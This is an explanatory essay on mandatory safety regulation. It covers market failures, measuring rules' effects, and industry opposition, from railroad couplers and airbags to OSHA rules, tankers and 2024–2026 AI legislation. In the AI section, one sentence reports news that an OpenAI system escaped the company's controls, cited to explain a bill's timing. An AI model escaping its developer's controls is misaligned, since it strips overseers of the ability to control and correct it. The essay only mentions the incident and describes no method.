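# Compelled safety standards: what makes compliance and enforcement work when industry objects

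## What a compelled safety standard is and how its success is judged

A compelled safety standard is a safety requirement that the law imposes on firms whether or not they agree to it. Governments have imposed such standards on shipowners, railways, carmakers, factories, chemical works and nuclear plants, and in the 2020s on companies that train the most capable AI models. *Safety Regulations*, an encyclopedia article by Haworth, defines the wider class as mandatory requirements that aim to prevent or reduce injury. This class also includes duties on individuals, such as wearing a safety belt. Rules for firms pose a particular difficulty because the party that pays for a precaution is often not the party that an accident would hurt.

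Compliance means doing what the rule requires, which may or may not reduce harm. Enforcement means detecting violations and responding with a warning, a fine, an order to stop work or a prosecution. Haworth holds that enforcement is most productive when it raises compliance, and less so when it only detects offenders. On that view, many prosecutions may be a sign that a rule is failing.

The main alternative is self-regulation, in which firms or their association set the safety rules and police themselves. A recent example is the safety framework, a document in which an AI developer describes how it assesses and limits severe risks. Several developers published these frameworks before any law required it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outsiders had so far done little to assess whether the companies follow them.

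### Why firms may spend too little on safety

It is fair to ask anyone who wants the law to step in to identify a market failure, and in hazardous industries they often can. Without such a failure, there is a respectable case that no rule is needed. If buyers know how dangerous each product is, they will avoid the risky ones or pay less for them, and a careless firm loses money. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) starts from the benchmark that companies invest the socially optimal amount in product safety when information is perfect and markets function well. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, draws the corollary that injuries alone do not prove that a product is too dangerous.

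One failure arises when a product harms people who took no part in the sale. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians and other drivers, whose injuries do not lower the price of the car. Liability law is supposed to correct this by having courts make a firm pay for the damage it does. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified two ways this can fail. The firm may be unable to pay in full, or nobody may sue.

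An invented example shows how much the first of these can matter. Suppose a company with assets of $100 million runs a plant that has a 1% chance each year of an accident costing $1 billion. A safety system that halves the chance would save society $5 million a year on average. But the company can lose no more than its $100 million, so the system is worth only $500,000 a year to its owners. If it costs $1 million a year, they will not buy it, even though its benefit to society is five times its cost.

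How far this applies depends on the industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of frontier AI, finds little evidence that the major developers would be unable to pay, and gives more weight to competition. But it predicts that developers will escape liability for some harms that arise from many AI systems interacting, because victims would find it very hard to prove which system caused the damage.

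The regulator is not the better judge in every case. Shavell also weighs administrative costs and the possibility that firms know more about their own risks than the regulator does. In his formal model, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, he concludes that neither liability nor regulation alone leads to the right level of precaution, and that society generally does best to use both.

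Competition can also put careful firms at a disadvantage. A firm that tests for longer, or drops a lucrative but dangerous product, bears a cost that its rivals avoid, and it may lose the advantage of being first to market. Askell and colleagues treat this as a collective action problem: each company might prefer that all were careful, but none wants to be careful alone. A rule that binds every competitor removes this disadvantage, which helps explain why firms sometimes ask for regulation, as Microsoft did for facial recognition. Askell and colleagues concede that their argument is weaker when being first is worth little, since there is then less pressure to cut corners. This can happen because late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

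Competition may even increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, because lower accident costs help each of them take business from the others. The supplier may spend too little, because its fees do not capture the full value of its safety work. These results assume that the agencies themselves bear the losses from accidents, through penalties or damaged reputations, and the model excludes catastrophic risks. Competition can therefore favour safety when careless firms bear the losses they cause, but the cases where they do not are harder.

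Even buyers who care about safety may be unable to tell whether a product is safe. A passenger cannot evaluate aviation software, and Askell and colleagues expect AI companies' customers to be in much the same position. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, governments have a similar problem, because developers keep private much of what they know about the data they used, the safety problems that came up during development and how their models performed in internal tests. When nobody outside the firm can tell a safe product from a dangerous one, the safe one cannot sell for more.

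### The five links between a rule and less harm

A compelled safety standard prevents injuries only if the rule addresses the real hazard, outsiders can observe compliance, someone checks for it, violation costs the firm more than compliance, and compliance reduces harm. Haworth reduces these to two conditions, that the required measure can prevent the injury and that the process of regulation works.

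The loss of the Titanic in 1912 is a case of near-perfect compliance with a rule that was inadequate for the hazard. The Board of Trade, the British department then responsible for merchant shipping, set the number of lifeboats by the size of the ship. A member of Parliament explained that May that any ship of 10,000 tons or more had to carry sixteen boats under davits, the small cranes that lower them, and that the Titanic carried sixteen (Hansard, 1912). The requirement did not increase for larger ships. According to Museums Worcestershire's *Not Enough Boats for All* (2021), the Titanic's boats, including four collapsible ones, had 1,178 places, 216 more than the law required, but there were 2,228 people on board.

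The Titanic complied with the lifeboat scale when it sailed. Almost a year before the May debate, an advisory committee had told the Board that a ship of 45,000 tons should have twenty-four boats under davits, and the Board had not acted. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, in *Board of Trade's Administration*, considered the charge that officials had failed to keep the rules up to date. By October, Hansard records, the Commons was discussing the "very grave censure" that Lord Mersey, who led the inquiry, had passed on the Board.

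Whether outsiders can observe compliance depends a good deal on how the rule is designed. If manufacturers must preset a limit on water temperature in the heater, inspectors can check it at the factory, whereas a rule that householders turn the dial down would require checking every home. A ship's load line, the mark on its hull showing how deep it may lawfully sit, can be read from the quay. Someone still has to check the mark, however, and Haworth warns that selective enforcement can make a rule ineffective for the group that enforcers ignore.

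The expected cost of a violation is the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If a firm has a one-in-fifty chance of paying a $100,000 fine, the expected cost is $2,000. A firm that ignores its reputation will therefore violate the standard if doing so saves it $10,000.

The most awkward failure occurs when firms satisfy the rule but harm continues. Haworth describes motorcyclists who object to helmet laws and avoid police attention by wearing "toy" helmets, which give little or no protection. The industrial equivalent is a safety plan that a company writes, files and never consults.

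Weaknesses in the links of this chain multiply, so a rule can have a small effect even when each link looks tolerable on its own. For example, if a rule addresses the cause of half the deaths in an industry, firms responsible for 60% of the danger comply, and compliance halves the risk from that cause, total deaths fall by 15% (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5). If any of the three factors were zero, the rule would prevent no deaths.

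### Three meanings of success

People who say that a safety law "worked" may mean that firms comply with it, that harm has fallen, or that harm has fallen because of the law. Inspection records can establish whether firms comply, and casualty statistics can establish whether harm has fallen. Showing that the law caused the fall requires an estimate of what would have happened without it.

Suppose an industry causes 100 deaths a year, and that number is falling by 10% a year because equipment is improving. Annual deaths over the next five years will be 90, 81, 73, 66 and 59. A government that passes a useless law at the start of this period can point, five years later, to 41 fewer deaths a year. It can also add up each year's difference from 100 and claim that the law saved 131 lives, when in fact it saved none.

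The same error can hide the benefit of a good law. The table compares the useless law with two useful ones, again with invented figures. In the last row, the industry is growing, so deaths would have risen by 10% a year without the law.

| Case | Deaths in year 0 | Year 5 without the law | Year 5 with the law | Apparent effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless law, falling trend | 100 | 59 | 59 | 41 fewer | none |
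| Useful law, falling trend | 100 | 59 | 50 | 50 fewer | 9 fewer |
| Useful law, rising trend | 100 | 161 | 120 | 20 more | 41 fewer |

*Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation* describes the most demanding part of judging a rule after the fact as establishing a credible counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the rule. An essay on evaluation in The Regulatory Review ranks randomised experiments as the best way to do this, followed by observational studies that use statistics to isolate the rule's effect and, where those are not feasible, closely matched case studies. The essay also advises evaluators to weigh costs against benefits and to measure the ultimate problem wherever they can, which for a safety rule means deaths and injuries. Many rules apply only to new products, so an evaluation done too soon will find little effect. Haworth notes, for example,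 that a requirement for electrical safety switches in new homes takes many years to reach a large share of the housing stock.

American coal mining shows what the better methods can reveal. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues report that more than 100,000 workers have died since 1900, and attribute the dramatic fall in deaths over the twentieth century to regulation, technological change and a general emphasis on safety. In *Can Government Regulate Safety?*, Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980) tried to isolate the effect of regulation with an interrupted time-series analysis, which projects the trend from before a law and tests whether the actual figures depart from it once the law is in force. They examined the three major federal laws of the period, from 1941, 1952 and 1969, and found that the 1941 and 1969 laws significantly reduced the fatality rate.

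The 1969 result has some independent support. Weeks and Fox (1983), in *Fatality Rates and Regulatory Policies in Bituminous Coal Mining, United States, 1959-1981*, found no decline in the death rate of underground miners from 1950 to 1969 and a significant decline from 1970 to 1980. The flat rate before 1970 weakens the objection that deaths were falling anyway. They also report a rise in deaths in the early 1980s, when the government loosened the rules and employed fewer inspectors.

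The Cato Institute's *Saving Lives or Wasting Resources?* takes the opposite view of a later law, the Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, and argues that it probably slowed a historic trend towards safer mines by replacing cooperation with sanctions. Both positions can be right, since the laws differ. Still, the flat years before 1969 count against the idea that mines were steadily getting safer and regulators could only interrupt the trend. A time series cannot rule out the effect of some other change in the same years as the law, so an evaluator also needs a comparable group of mines that the law did not cover.

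### When disasters are rare

Coal mining killed people often enough for a change in the death rate to be visible, but many safety rules exist to prevent events that happen once in a generation or never. In *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), Coglianese and Menzies concede that the effectiveness of such rules is inherently hard to assess because the failures they target are so rare. Their article summarises a 2017 report on the regulation of high-hazard industries by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, written at the request of the federal agency for pipelines and hazardous materials. Coglianese was a member of the committee, and Menzies was its staff director.

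The arithmetic supports them. If the yearly risk of a disaster is p, and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. The largest risk compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the p that makes this chance 5%. For thirty years, that is 9.5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut to surgeons who report no deaths in their operations, which is to divide three by the number of trials. For thirty years, the shortcut gives 10%. Thirty years without a disaster are therefore compatible with a yearly risk of about one in ten, and it would take about 300 such years to lower that limit to one in a hundred.

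Comparing two regimes is no easier. Suppose a new rule halves the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of thirty clean years is 55% under the old regime and 74% under the new one, so a clean record is weak evidence of even this large an improvement. Pooling data from many sites helps, since a hundred similar plants accumulate 300 plant-years in three years, but only if the plants do not share a flaw that could cause several to fail at once.

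One in ten is the upper limit the record allows, and using it as the best estimate would be a mistake. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such cautious bounds can backfire when used in later decisions. They recommend a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what is already known about the risk and updates it with the clean record. The result depends heavily on the starting point. An analyst who first treats every possible yearly risk as equally likely will put the risk at about 3% after thirty clean years. An analyst who starts from an estimate of one accident in 1,000 plant-years, and gives it the weight of 1,000 plant-years of experience at similar plants, will put it at 0.1%.

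In practice, judgements about rare disasters rely on knowledge from outside the disaster record and on evidence that the earlier links hold. Coglianese and Menzies apply this to management-based rules, which require a firm to write and follow its own plan for controlling risk but do not require a proven fall in accidents. They say that whether such rules work depends on the firm's capacity to plan and the regulator's ability to audit and inspect. For AI, the outside knowledge is also limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that other safety-critical industries often have to meet quantifiable reliability thresholds, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

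## How a mandate passes against opposition

Opponents of a proposed safety mandate usually start with an advantage. Suppose a rule would cost ten manufacturers $10 million each and give 100 million customers a benefit worth $2 each. The benefits are twice the costs, so the rule is worth having. But each manufacturer has $10 million at stake, while a customer's $2 is too little to justify the time it takes to write to a legislator.

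James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), a set of teaching notes from Stanford GSB, lays out the four combinations. In what Wilson called client politics, a few firms benefit while the whole public bears the costs, and the firms tend to get what they want. Under most safety rules, a few firms bear the costs and the whole public benefits. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics, because such a law usually needs somebody to take up the cause of people who have not organised themselves. Melnick, another political scientist, describes how the same reasoning applies to clean air. Each citizen gains only a little from it, so lawmakers who respond to interest groups will give it too little weight.

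Many safety mandates pass despite industry opposition. A disaster can hold the public's attention for a few months, and a campaigner can hold it for longer, as Samuel Plimsoll did over the overloading of British ships. Unions can do more than either, because they are already organised and their members suffer the injuries. Wansley (2015) argues that supporters of a public-interest rule who face powerful private groups sometimes do best to "fight fire with fire". One way is to find another group with as much at stake as the opponents. That group may be part of the industry, since a firm that has already paid for a precaution gains if the law makes its rivals pay too.

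### When the industry wants the rule

That last possibility should worry supporters of a safety rule. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to keep out new competitors. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

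Stigler's most detailed example is truck weight limits, which a legislator could easily defend as protecting the public. Every American state had them by the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the country, Stigler found looser limits where farms had more trucks, where the railways' average haul was longer (trucks competed with them less on long hauls) and where the roads were better. Together these factors explained half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

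Stigler thought that regulation rarely places a real burden on an industry. Wilson considered such theories misguided and, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test them. Evidence can partly distinguish the two accounts. If incumbents obtain a rule for their own benefit, they should support it before it passes, and it should cost them less than it costs their competitors. In the American cases below, most of the industry fought the rule, which is hard to reconcile with Stigler's general claim, although some firms stood to gain from each rule.

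### Automatic couplers, 1893

American railroad workers in the 1880s joined cars by hand with a link and pin, and slowed trains by turning hand brakes on top of the moving cars. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) reports that accidents in 1893 injured one trainman in nine and killed one in 115. Coupling accounted for 44% of the casualties.

The railroads generally opposed safety legislation, citing its cost and the expected harm to their operations, while the unions supported it. Wrecks such as the 1876 bridge collapse at Ashtabula, Ohio, had also frightened passengers, but Congress did not act until more than sixteen years after that collapse. By then the industry had begun to split, because several states had passed conflicting railway laws and some railroads preferred a single federal rule. The Safety Appliance Act of March 1893 set one, requiring automatic couplers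 on every car in interstate traffic, and enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control the train.

The act also solved a coordination problem. Freight cars travelled over many companies' lines, and an automatic coupler keeps workers from having to go between two cars only if both cars have compatible couplers. If half of all cars have them and trains are made up at random, only a quarter of the couplings are automatic (0.5 × 0.5). A railroad that equipped its own fleet early would therefore pay the full price for a fraction of the benefit. The car builders' association had started work on a common standard before the law passed, but railroads still had an incentive to let others buy first, which the act's binding deadline removed.

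The opponents still won several concessions. The act gave railroads nearly five years, until 1 January 1898, to fit couplers and brakes, and let the Interstate Commerce Commission, which enforced it, extend the deadline. The railroads asked for more time and got it, so the act did not take full effect until 1 August 1900. The fine was $100 for each violation. Cars that stayed within one state were exempt until 1903, when Congress closed the loophole because of the trouble it had caused. The act did help injured workers in court by barring railroads from arguing that a man who kept working with illegal equipment had accepted the risk.

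Casualties in coupling fell a long way. The rates below come from the counts in McDonald, divided by the number of trainmen.

| Year | Killed | Injured | Killed per 1,000 trainmen | Injured per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 181 | 5,539 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1897 | 147 | 4,698 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1900 | 188 | 3,803 | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1902 | 141 | 2,457 | 0.63 | 10.9 |
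| 1904 | 269 | 3,506 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

McDonald credits the law with saving many lives, but the death figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. The largest fall came between 1893 and 1894, almost four years before the original deadline and during a depression that cut railway traffic. In 1904, with the law in full force, the death rate was nearly back to its level of ten years earlier. The *Railway Age Gazette*, a trade journal, suggested in 1910 that better reporting had hidden part of the improvement. The injury figures are stronger evidence, because the rate fell by more than 60% between 1897 and 1902, when the railroads had to finish equipping their cars. Some of that drop would have come without a law, as railroads replaced old stock, but the figures cannot show how much.

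### Airbags and the uses of delay

The American airbag rule took much longer. In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed requiring passive restraints in cars. These protect people without any action on their part, and include airbags and belts that close automatically with the door. In 1972 the department required them in cars built from August 1975. Until then, manufacturers could fit ordinary belts with an interlock that prevented the engine from starting unless people in the front seats had buckled up. Motorists hated the interlock so much that Congress banned it in 1974.

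After that the rule changed with the administration. One Secretary of Transportation suspended it in 1976, the next revived it in 1977, and the Reagan administration rescinded it in 1981. Its stated reason was that the rule might not protect many people, because manufacturers planned to comply almost entirely with the weakest device permitted, automatic belts that occupants could detach.

Car insurers sued the government for rescinding its passive-restraint rule. They pay for crash injuries, so they had the concentrated interest in safety that motorists lacked. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held the rescission arbitrary and capricious. All nine justices agreed on the central point, that if detachable belts were the problem, the department should at least have considered requiring airbags. The Court wrote that the industry had "waged the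 regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" and counted some sixty official notices on the subject.

The Court sent the matter back to the department without requiring airbags. In 1984 the department issued a new rule that would phase in from the 1987 models, but would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat-belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers then lobbied for belt laws, which did some good, but too few states qualified. In 1991 Congress passed a statute requiring airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year, nearly three decades after the first proposal.

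Neither side forecast the results well. The department estimated in 1977 that passive restraints would save about 12,000 lives a year. The federal road safety agency's later estimates for frontal airbags are below 3,000 a year, partly because far more people now wear belts. Critics correctly warned that the bags could injure children. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to inflating airbags, most of them in cars built before 1998. The delay probably still led to many more deaths than that, but an earlier mandate would have used cruder airbags.

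### Cotton dust

Textile workers who breathe cotton dust can develop byssinosis, or brown lung, a crippling respiratory disease. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the dust limit in yarn manufacturing from 1,000 to 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air, with looser limits for weaving and other work. Unions wanted the rule, as did the Brown Lung Association, formed by retired mill workers in the Carolinas, but the industry sued.

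Litigation was a promising tactic for industry because the 1970 law that created OSHA required the agency to protect workers' health "to the extent feasible", and only the courts could settle what that meant. Industry won in 1980, when the Supreme Court set aside OSHA's limit on benzene, a cause of leukaemia, because the agency had not first shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk. OSHA did not issue a replacement until 1987. In the cotton dust case, textile manufacturers argued that a rule's benefits must also justify its costs. The Court rejected this in 1981, holding that Congress had placed workers' health above every consideration except whether protection was achievable.

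*Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, reports that brown lung afterward fell from 20% of the workforce to about 1%. OSHA had expected compliance to cost textile manufacturers $280.3 million a year, but it actually cost about $82.8 million, both in 1982 dollars.

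Much of the difference came from new machinery. OSHA had based its estimate on fitting hoods, fans and filters to old equipment, but the mills, under pressure from foreign competitors, replaced or rebuilt it. The modern machines ran faster, needed less labour and produced less dust. This makes the rule look cheap, but if the mills would have modernised anyway, some of the decline in brown lung was due to foreign competition rather than the rule.

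### Were the cost forecasts right?

Supporters of regulation often say that industry always exaggerates the cost, and they often cite cotton dust as an example. The Office of Technology Assessment's review of eight OSHA rules tests this claim only indirectly, because it mainly compared the agency's own estimates with what happened afterwards. The opponents' predictions it records are usually that businesses would close or that compliance would be impossible, with no dollar figure.

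| Rule and industry | Forecast cost | Actual cost | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | about $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | Compliance was easier than expected |
| Cotton dust, textiles, 1978 | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year | Mills modernised |
| Lead, secondary smelters, 1978 | $150 million of investment | $20 million at most | Most plants did not install the controls |
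| Ethylene oxide, hospitals, 1984 | $23.7 million a year | at least modestly higher | Extra ventilation; many went beyond the rule |
| Formaldehyde, foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | $6.0 million a year | Foundries bought cleaner resins |
| Grain dust, 1987 | $41.4–68.8 million a year, before savings | unknown | Too little data |
| Power presses, 1988 | $49–77 million a year, against savings of $182 million | almost no adoption | Nobody would certify the presses |
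| Window-cleaning platforms, 1989 | net saving of $1.7 million a year | between a $0.6 million saving and a $0.4 million cost | Fewer tall buildings went up |

Opponents' predictions were most wrong about vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC. When OSHA cut the exposure limit from 500 parts per million to 1, industry said this was infeasible and would threaten most of its plants. OSHA's own consultant also thought it infeasible. The agency allowed up to seven years for the engineering changes, but manufacturers complied within eighteen months. One company introduced a process that removed vinyl chloride and also made PVC more efficiently. Opponents of the grain rule also predicted closures, but few if any facilities closed.

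Firms complied for less than the forecast cost under only three of the eight rules. Spending on the lead rule was also low, but this was because most smelters did not meet the limit. OSHA reduced the limit in smelters that recycle old batteries from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre and counted on new smelting technology to make this possible. The one American smelter that used the favoured process went bankrupt. In 1994 most plants still exceeded even the old limit and relied on respirators and washing facilities. Workers' blood lead did fall, partly because other rules had reduced lead in the wider environment. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that many more smelters would probably have closed if the industry had spent what OSHA expected. Lead is therefore the opponents' strongest case, although a simple comparison of forecast and actual spending would suggest they were wrong.

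Complying with the rule on ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment, cost more than forecast, though many hospitals chose to keep exposure well below the legal limit because they feared lawsuits. The power press rule was meant to save money by letting factories use a sensor to trigger the machine, but it required an outside body to certify the equipment, and potential certifiers declined because of the liability risk. Neither OSHA nor most of the rule's critics had foreseen this.

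Industry lobbying only partly explains the high estimates. OSHA also had to be able to prove in court that a rule was feasible, so it tended to assume conventional equipment and leave out cheaper methods that were not yet well established. The sample is small and leans towards controversial rules. It seems reasonable to give little credit to predictions of ruin, but sometimes a good deal to predictions that a particular technology will not be ready in time.

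### The same fight over AI

California's first attempt to regulate the most capable AI models failed. Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of these models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic, a rival developer, secured amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

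Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed Wiener's Senate Bill 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it omits the earlier bill's shutdown and audit requirements. Anthropic endorsed it. The leading companies were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the law required little new of them. That helps explain why it passed, but it also makes SB 53 weak evidence that a legislature can impose a burdensome duty on this industry.

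Opponents of state laws also asked Congress for federal pre-emption, a national law that overrides state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a second attempt, in a defence bill, also failed, and that a third followed in June 2026. President Trump had meanwhile pursued part of the same goal by executive order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that his December 2025 order set up a task force to sue states and withheld some broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but pressure can still lead a state to weaken its own. Colorado replaced its AI act with a weaker one in May 2026, before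 any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and the AI company xAI.

In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia's AI bill, which would have required published safety plans and incident reports, cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed". Fiefia later unseated a senator from his own party with 69.5% of the vote.

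In the third congressional attempt, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed to freeze state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for federal duties on the largest developers. These included outside audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Unions and consumer groups rejected the trade, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) explains that the sponsors then split up the draft and put the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. They introduced it the same week news broke that an OpenAI system had escaped the company's controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan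 for controlling AI* (2026). The incident may have helped the bill but did not inspire it, since the sponsors had published their draft seven weeks earlier.

Forecasts of ruinous cost have reappeared too. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption. Almost none of the estimate is compliance costs, and it rests on the group's own assumptions.

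In 2025, after the EU had passed its AI Act, dozens of chief executives asked for a two-year pause. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The first of these duties had been due to take effect within days. Firms had a reasonable complaint, because the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready, but the postponement also gives them another sixteen months to seek further changes.

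### Conversion or strategy?

By 2026 large AI companies were asking for national rules. In May, analysts quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) said major technology firms were increasingly lobbying for federal standards that would override state law. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. The same month, Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits.

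Some of the industry's support for federal rules is consistent with its earlier positions. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, it argued that the federal government should regulate the most capable models. But audits twice a year by people with full access to company records are a real burden, and developers that resisted SB 1047 and now accept such audits have changed their position. Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit fits only in part. The FRONTIER Act would do little to keep small competitors out, because it would apply only to developers that train models above a very high computing threshold. Incumbents would gain a single set of rules, as the railroads did in 1893. But the railroads had to buy couplers in exchange, whereas the ten-year ban proposed in 2025 would have removed state AI rules without replacing them.

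In November 2026, after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan began to rework the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than itself. This change may help to separate the companies' motives. A company that mainly wants its competitors bound to a decent standard could accept it, but one that mainly wants to escape California's and New York's laws would get very little from it. At a debate in December, the CCIA's president said that pre-emption "for its own sake" was not the aim, but that companies needed one standard they could follow in all fifty states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A federal minimum would not give them that. Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, had not agreed to the change by the start of December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026,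 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

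## What the rule requires

A safety rule can apply when a firm plans, when it acts, or when the results appear. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules on this basis. A prescriptive rule names the device or practice the firm must use. A performance standard sets a measured result and leaves the means to the firm. A management-based rule requires the firm to write and follow its own plan. For a factory that handles a toxic gas, the law could require a particular type of valve, cap the concentration of gas in the air workers breathe, or order the company to work out how gas might escape and how to prevent it.

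| | Prescriptive rule | Performance standard | Management-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm must do | Use the named device or practice | Achieve the measured result by any lawful means | Analyse its hazards, write a plan and follow it |
| What an inspector can check | Whether the device is present and working | Whether the firm or product passes a test | Whether the plan is adequate, and whether records and practice match it |
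| When it suits the hazard | Firms are alike and a good remedy is known | Results are cheap to measure | Firms differ and results are hard to measure |
| How it tends to fail | It blocks better methods, or the risk moves elsewhere | The firm passes the test but defeats its purpose | The plan exists only on paper |

Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning is mostly about costs. If all firms use similar and stable technology, the regulator can find a good remedy once and impose it on everyone. If results are cheap to measure, the regulator can require a result without knowing the remedy. OSHA's cotton dust limit worked this way, so mills could meet it with new machines. Where firms vary and results are hard to measure, neither approach works well, but requiring firms to plan makes use of their better knowledge of their own hazards.

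Many regimes mix the three. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, requires meat plants to write safety plans and sets limits on Salmonella in their products.

### Double hulls

The American rule on oil tankers shows the strengths of prescriptive rules. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled millions of gallons of crude oil. The next year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required new tankers to have double hulls. These have two layers of steel with an empty space between them, so that a rock can tear the outer layer without releasing oil. A surveyor can confirm that the second hull is there by checking the drawings and climbing into the space, and an owner cannot remove it once the ship is at sea.

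When Congress required double hulls, a minority of ships had already used them for years, according to MarineLink's *Regulation of Ship Design and Construction* (2008), by the maritime lawyer Dennis Bryant. Bryant objects that the act accepts no alternative, however effective. Naval architects have little reason to develop and test a safer tanker if nobody may use it in American waters.

One such alternative is the mid-deck tanker, which has a horizontal deck dividing its cargo tanks. The oil below this deck presses outward less strongly than the sea presses inward, so if the bottom tears, water tends to flow in and keep most of the oil aboard. International rules adopted in 1992 allow designs that protect as well as a double hull, but a mid-deck tanker is a poor investment because it cannot call at American ports. The lost benefit is hard to estimate because it would have come from ships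 that nobody built.

Hale, Borys and Adams (2011), in *Regulatory Overload*, make the same complaint about detailed rules in general. Regulators often react to change more slowly than companies, so a rule can hold an industry to outdated methods. The obvious solution is to let firms use any alternative they can show is at least as safe, but somebody must then judge whether it is. For a tanker, that means estimating how much oil each design would lose in many kinds of accident. Inspection also becomes harder, and the rule starts to resemble a performance standard.

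### The ban on deck cargo

Prescription can fail even when firms obey the rule. In 1839 the British Parliament restricted cargo on deck because it believed deck loads greatly increased losses of ships and seamen. It repealed the law in 1862. In *Safety regulation at sea*, Sjostrom (2000) studied timber trade data from 1850 to 1872 and concluded that the law had increased losses.

The proposed mechanism is substitution. A ship without a deck load earns less per voyage and is, other things being equal, safer. Its owner might then hire a smaller crew, drop other precautions or make up the lost revenue in a more dangerous way, and the crew might take less care. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ship has a 3% chance of being lost on a voyage, and deck cargo accounts for one percentage point of this. A ban cuts the risk to 2% if nothing else changes. But if the owner's cost-cutting raises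 the remaining risk by three-quarters, to 3.5%, the ship is in more danger than before. In this example, the ban increases the total risk if the other risks rise by more than half.

The data begin eleven years after the ban, so they allow a comparison of the years under the ban with the years after its repeal, but not with the years before the ban. Around 1862, iron hulls were also spreading, trade routes were shifting and the recording of wrecks was improving, so a fall in losses after the repeal may owe little to the repeal itself. The best check would be a comparison with a similar trade that never carried deck cargo, over the same years.

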